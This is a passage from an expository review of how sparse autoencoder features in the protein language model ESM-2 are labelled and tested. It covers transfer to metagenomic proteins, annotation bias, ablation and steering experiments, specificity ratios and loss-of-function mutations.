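Most features in layer 4 fire on metagenomic proteins, but geometry predicts where they fire with a PR-AUC above 0.5 for only 376 of the layer's 10,240 features. On Swiss-Prot proteins, about 575 features in this layer had a PR-AUC above 0.6. At least 200 of those therefore fell to 0.5 or below on the metagenomic proteins, or didn't fire on them at all. Their labels may still be correct, because AlphaFold's predictions are less reliable for metagenomic proteins, and a badly predicted structure can make a correct geometric label fail.

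The strand feature f/8518 transferred well, with a PR-AUC of 0.62 on Swiss-Prot and an average of 0.73 on the six metagenomic families where it fired. In Setlur and colleagues' example, it marks a similar twisted sheet in both kinds of protein. A biologist would learn something about the unknown protein's shape, but nothing about its function.

The figures for families are less convincing than those for features, because a family counts if at least one feature passes. With thousands of features, some families may pass by chance. A comparison with shuffled activations would show how many.

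### Why well-studied families get more labels

Das, Lee and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Functional classification of CATH superfamilies* that fewer than 1% of UniProt proteins had been characterized experimentally. Automatic tools extend what is known about the characterized proteins to their relatives. InterPro covers more than 200 million sequences this way, but its models can recognize only families that someone has already described.

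Short motifs have a similar problem. ELM, the database used to evaluate MotifAE, covers only eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, so a feature for a motif found only in bacteria has no entry to match. Training a classifier on the known motifs wouldn't remove the bias because, as *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* points out, such classifiers are biased towards their training data.

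Uneven coverage can also give a feature the wrong name. Suppose a feature fires on one residue of a binding pocket that kinases share with an unstudied family. The sample contains 100 kinases, all annotated, and the feature fires on every one.

| Proteins from the unstudied family | Precision for "kinase" | Recall | F1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | "Kinase" |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | "Kinase" |
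| 300 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 | No label |

The feature responds to the same pocket in every row, so the best label would describe that pocket. But the label it gets depends on how many unstudied proteins are in the sample. Since Swiss-Prot favours well-studied proteins, the feature would probably be labelled "kinase". A researcher who then found the feature active on a metagenomic protein might mistake that protein for a kinase.

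One could check whether the unlabelled protein has kinase-specific residues outside the pocket. If it has the pocket but not those residues, the label is too narrow. If it has both, it would be worth testing whether the protein transfers phosphate groups.

### What if a feature has no label at all?

When Adams and colleagues find a feature that helps predict a protein property but has no known function, they hypothesize that it plays a role in an unknown mechanism. This is a reasonable starting point for research, but the feature may have a more ordinary explanation.

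A feature may have no label because it is more specific than any category. If it fires on one subtype of kinase that accounts for 25 of the 100 kinases in a sample, its precision for "kinase" is 1 but its recall is 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4, too low for a match. Someone could recognize this case by checking that all the active residues lie in annotated kinases, and then comparing those 25 proteins with the other 75.

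A feature may also be meaningless. Jedryszek and colleagues think SAEs are most useful for suggesting hypotheses about unlabelled features, but they recommend validating these hypotheses independently because of the multiple-comparisons problem.

Lindsey's study shows how misleading missing annotations can be. Of about 600 phage proteins of unknown function, about 90 had ESM-2 vectors far from those of any protein with a known function. Many of these formed small clusters, as undiscovered families might. But a search of all known sequences found near-identical matches for 94% of the 600. Only 32 had no relative, and seven of those were among the 90 that had looked new. Structure prediction found no new folds among the 32.

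Of the proteins with a match, 82% matched a protein that was itself uncharacterized. Only about 10% of the matches had a specific function that the original phage database had missed. So most of the proteins were already in the databases, but nobody had studied them. Lindsey used ESM-2's vectors rather than SAE features, but the same order of checks would work for an unlabelled feature. An AI research platform ran Lindsey's experiments and drafted the report under the authors' direction.

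| Possible reason for the missing label | Computational check | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is meaningless | Look for a shared sequence pattern or local structure in unrelated proteins, and retrain the SAE | No pattern in new proteins, and no similar feature after retraining |
| The pattern is known, but the concept list is too short | Search other databases and the literature | An existing description that predicts where the feature fires in new proteins |
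| The feature is more specific than the category | Compare the proteins in the category that activate it with those that don't | A consistent difference at or near the active residues |
| Nobody has studied the pattern | Search for relatives by sequence, then by structure | Mutations of the active residues that change what the protein does |

The laboratory test in the last row needs a control, because changing almost any buried residue can unfold a protein and destroy its function. Researchers would also have to mutate nearby residues where the feature doesn't fire and check that all the altered proteins still fold. If only the mutations at residues where the feature fires changed binding or catalysis, the feature would mark a functional site even though no database had a name for it.

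## Does changing a feature have the effect its label implies?

The labels described so far are based on when a feature fires, not on what it does to the model's output. A feature's encoder computes how strongly it fires from the model's vector, and its decoder determines what it adds back to that vector. Liu and Deng point out that either side can be interpretable without the other. A feature could fire precisely on the cysteines that bind zinc and still have almost no influence on the model's predictions.

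To find out, researchers change the feature's activation and let the rest of the model run as usual. Ablation sets the activation to zero, and steering sets it to some other chosen value. In Simon and Zou's version, the new vector is

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_j(x)\big)\,d_j$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the feature's normal activation, $c$ is the chosen value and $d_j$ is the feature's decoder vector. The SAE never reconstructs $x$ perfectly, but they add the reconstruction error back, so $x'$ differs from $x$ only along $d_j$. Any change in the predictions then comes from this one feature.

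According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests whether a feature is necessary on the inputs tested, and steering suggests whether it is sufficient in a particular context. But *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies text models, found that ablation often understates a feature's role because the model recovers the missing information from another position. For example, ablating f/4616 at one glycine in a collagen would leave many other glycines for the model to use. Steering avoids this problem but can push the model into a state that no natural protein produces.

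### Raising a feature on one glycine

Simon and Zou steered features on a very short sequence, in which the question mark is a hidden residue:

```
MGPP?PP
```

The hidden residue is three positions after the visible glycine, where a collagen repeat would have its next glycine. Activations were changed only at the visible glycine, and the model's predicted probability of glycine was recorded at each position.

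Raising the three collagen features, f/4616, f/4970 and f/10003, together or individually made glycine more probable at both the steered and hidden positions. The three features that best match glycine in general, with F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86, affected only the steered position. (Two of them are f/6581 and f/781, but the preprint gives three different feature numbers for the third.) Three arbitrarily chosen features, f/0, f/1000 and f/10000, also had less effect on the hidden position than the collagen features.

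The experiment therefore distinguishes features that look alike on a collagen sequence and shows that the effect spreads from one position to another. The collagen features are in layer 4 of six, so the last two layers must carry the change between positions. In a longer sequence with several hidden residues, the effect continued along the repeat and faded at around the fifth. A variant without prolines, `MGEK?DK`, gave similar results.

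In both short sequences, however, the hidden residue is where the repeat would have a glycine. The result would look the same if the collagen features made glycine more probable at any hidden residue nearby. Hiding the fourth or sixth residue instead would distinguish the two explanations, because a feature for glycine at every third residue shouldn't raise its probability there.

The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. Simon and Zou raised activations to as much as twice the highest value observed in natural proteins. *Many Are My Names* uses only the direction and consistency of steering effects as evidence, because the strength of steering is set by convention. The glycine result is good evidence by that standard, although Simon and Zou caution that they tested only a few sequences, which were rather constrained.

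### Does the written description of f/4616 fit?

Claude's summary of f/4616 mentions both collagen repeats and GTP-binding motifs. Steering the feature supports the collagen part. It also shows that an interval of three residues, which the summary leaves out, determines where the feature has its effect.

The experiment does not test the GTP part. A common GTP-binding motif, the P-loop, has the pattern GxxxxGK followed by serine or threonine, so its two fixed glycines are five positions apart. To test it, one could hide the second glycine in a real GTP-binding protein and raise f/4616 on the first. If glycine became more probable five positions later, the feature would help the model complete the motif. If glycine became more probable three positions later, the summary would be right about where the feature fires but misleading about its effect there.

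The effect may not be the same in both kinds of protein. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues for repeating an intervention in different contexts and measuring how similar the effects are. A feature can make a coherent contribution to a model's output without always promoting the same words or, in a protein model, the same amino acids.

### Steering features for protein families

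A label such as "beta-lactamase" is harder to test because it doesn't imply a change at one position, so Adams and colleagues looked at whole sequences. For each family-specific feature, they aligned sequences from the family to find the consensus, the most common residue at each position. They then set the feature's activation to between 0.5 and 4 times its maximum and measured the share of residues that stayed the same in the model's output. The residues with the highest consensus changed least.

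Adams and colleagues conclude that the steered sequences preserve the family's pattern of conservation. A family feature would be expected to have this effect, but any disturbance to the model could have it too, because ESM-2's predictions tend to be most certain at conserved positions. Suppose ESM-2 gives the correct amino acid a probability of 0.95 and the runner-up 0.03 at a conserved position, compared with 0.30 and 0.25 at a variable position. A disturbance that triples the runner-up's odds against the correct amino acid would change the prediction only at the variable position.

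The preprint doesn't compare these results with steering unrelated features by the same amount, so it's unclear how much of the effect is specific to the family feature. Its description of the method also doesn't mention adding the reconstruction error back, so some of the changes may come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. The reported average covers only the 168 features for which more than 20% of residues stayed the same at the lowest strength, so it leaves out features that disrupted the sequence more.

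A stricter test would start with proteins outside the family named in the label. If a feature represents the central helix of beta-lactamases, increasing its activation in a similar helix from another family should make the beta-lactamase residues more probable. Increasing the activation of an unrelated feature should not have this effect.

### Removing features and checking the predicted contacts

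Setlur and colleagues used ablation to test their geometric labels. Researchers can obtain a contact map from ESM-2-8M, although the model has no module that folds a protein into three dimensions. This table gives the probability that each pair of residues is close together in the folded protein, here within 12 Å.

They first examined f/373 in layer 4, whose best geometric predictor is the average distance along the sequence between a residue and its contacts. In the 20 proteins that activate f/373 most strongly, they reduced its activation using 11 strengths of ablation, from none to complete, and measured how this distance changed in the predicted contact map. The change was roughly proportional to the strength of the ablation, which they interpret as a sign of a causal relationship.

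The ablation changed the contact map, but proportionality is weak support for the label, because subtracting a small amount of almost any vector from a model's activity has an effect roughly proportional to the amount. If the label is right, removing f/373 should change this distance more than removing a comparable feature would.

The direction of the effect is also unclear, because the paper contradicts itself. According to the text, ablation reduces predicted contacts between residues 13 to 48 positions apart, but according to a figure caption, contacts between residues 25 to 48 positions apart become more probable. f/373 would promote such contacts if the text is right and suppress them if the caption is right. Mistakes about direction can also hide an effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a steering test whose first version pushed a feature the wrong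 way and measured an effect of exactly zero.

Setlur and colleagues then ablated 200 features across 947 proteins. For each feature, they compared the change in its main geometric measure with the change after ablating a control feature of similar sparsity. They report that "a significant proportion" of the features had a larger effect than their controls, but don't give the number in the text. The controls make this better evidence than the experiment on f/373. Ideally, each control would also match its feature in the size of the vector removed, because removing a larger vector tends to change the contact map more, whatever the feature represents.

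Setlur and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and claim only an effect on contacts. A contact map shows which residues are close together but doesn't directly describe how the chain bends or twists, so it is a poor way to test the label of f/8518, which fires on strongly twisted strands. To test that label, researchers would need to remove the feature in a model that predicts complete structures and see whether the strands straighten.

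### Is the effect specific to the label?

Removing almost any active feature changes something in the output. A label is supported only if the change is concentrated where the label implies. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measures this with a ratio, which in general form is

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{target}}|}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}|\Delta_k|}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the change in the output that the label refers to, and $\Delta_1$ to $\Delta_n$ are the changes in other outputs. A ratio of 10 means the target changed ten times as much as the others did on average. A ratio near 1 means the target changed about as much as the others, so the ablation's effect was general.

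The closest biological measurements come from Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) ablated 50 well-annotated features in each model and compared the effect on outputs related to the annotation with the effect on other outputs.

| | Geneformer, layer 11 | scGPT, layer 7 |
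|---|---|---|
| Median specificity | 2.36 | 0.98 |
| Features with a specificity above 2 | 60% | None |
| Features with a specificity above 10 | 12% | None |

In Geneformer, the most specific feature, with a specificity of 114.5, is labelled as inhibiting cell differentiation. In scGPT, removing a labelled feature affected the biology named in its label no more than other biology. Features in both models had plenty of annotations, so a good match to a database doesn't guarantee that a feature has the effect its label implies.

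No comparable figure seems to exist for the labelled features of a protein language model, but researchers could calculate one from the model's amino-acid predictions. For a zinc-finger feature, they would compare the probability of the correct residues at hidden zinc-binding positions with the same probability at other hidden positions in the protein.

### Mutations that silence a labelled feature

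Researchers can also change the protein and observe how the feature's activation changes. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (ICML 2026) trained SAEs on ESM-2's vectors for unmutated proteins and matched the features to annotations such as "kinase domain" and "ATP binding site". For each variant in which a mutation replaces one amino acid with another, it then counted the positions where a labelled feature was less active than in the unmutated protein.

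The more positions a mutation silenced in this way, the more function the protein had lost in deep mutational scanning experiments. The method didn't train on those laboratory measurements, so fitting the features to them can't explain the relationship. In five datasets of kinase activity, the silencing was concentrated in subdomain IX, which includes a long helix that helps hold the catalytic loop in place. Biologists already knew that disrupting this subdomain severely impairs the enzyme.

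This is useful evidence for the labels because it comes from experiments rather than another database. It shows that the labelled features carry information about whether a protein works, but not that each label is correct in detail. A damaging mutation usually makes a protein less typical of its family, which could weaken many of the features that fire on it. In a kinase, for example, features for "kinase domain", "ATP binding site" and "typical kinase sequence" might all weaken at once.

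Two comparisons would help distinguish these possibilities. If unlabelled features that fire on the same residues predicted the loss of function equally well, the labels would add little. If "ATP binding site" is accurate, its feature should respond more to mutations that prevent ATP from binding than to equally harmful mutations elsewhere in the kinase.

The correlation also does not show whether ESM-2 uses the features to score mutations. A mutation changes the model's vectors at many positions, and the drop in one feature's activation may be a side effect. A researcher could test this with steering by giving the model the mutated sequence, restoring the silenced feature to its original activation, and checking whether the model now scores the mutation as less harmful. If the score stayed the same, the feature would be a good indicator of damage but probably not part of how the model detects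 it.

### Describing a feature by its output or its weights

All these experiments start with a label based on activations, then test it. In research on text models, some descriptions include a feature's effect from the start. Liu and Deng discuss an earlier "output-centric" method, which calculates which words a feature makes more likely and uses them to improve a description written by a language model. Their own method uses only the weights.

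Besides the words a feature promotes, they calculate which words activate it, by comparing its encoder vector with the vectors that represent words at the model's input. They also calculate how the feature affects each attention head in the next layer:

$$q = \text{Norm}(d)\,W_Q, \qquad k = \text{Norm}(d)\,W_K$$

Here $d$ is the feature's decoder vector, Norm is the rescaling that the model applies before attention, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's weights. The vector $q$ describes how the feature changes which other positions its own position attends to. The vector $k$ describes how the feature changes how much other positions attend to its own position.

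These calculations can give very different results for the same dictionary. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the early layers correspond to a coherent group of input words, but hardly any correspond to a coherent group of output words. The pattern reverses near the end of the model, and over half of the features in the last layer promote a coherent group of words. An early feature may therefore respond to an obvious group of inputs without having any simple effect on the output.

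Liu and Deng checked the predicted effects by ablation. In each layer they tested, they removed 100 features that appeared to promote a coherent group of words and measured how much the score of each feature's top word changed. They compared each feature with a control that fired at the same position and had a similar size, but had no such group of words. The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the chosen features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

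No published study seems to have used either kind of description for the features of a protein model. A protein version could include positions, which would make it more informative than a ranking of twenty amino acids. One could steer a feature on one residue, hide its neighbours one at a time, and record how the probability of every amino acid changes up to 20 positions away on either side. Averaging over many proteins would give each feature a table of 820 numbers, for 41 positions and 20 amino acids. If the result on the short sequences holds more widely, glycine's probability would rise at every third position in the table for f/4616, but only at the steered residue in the table for f/6581.

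ESM-2's attention depends on the distance between two positions, so the attention calculation might find the same interval without any sequences. For a collagen feature, $k$ should make a glycine influence residues three positions away more than those two or four away. Features that mainly affect how the model relates distant parts of the chain would be harder to describe this way. Their effects might appear as small changes to many amino acids, and the contact map would be a better place to look for them.
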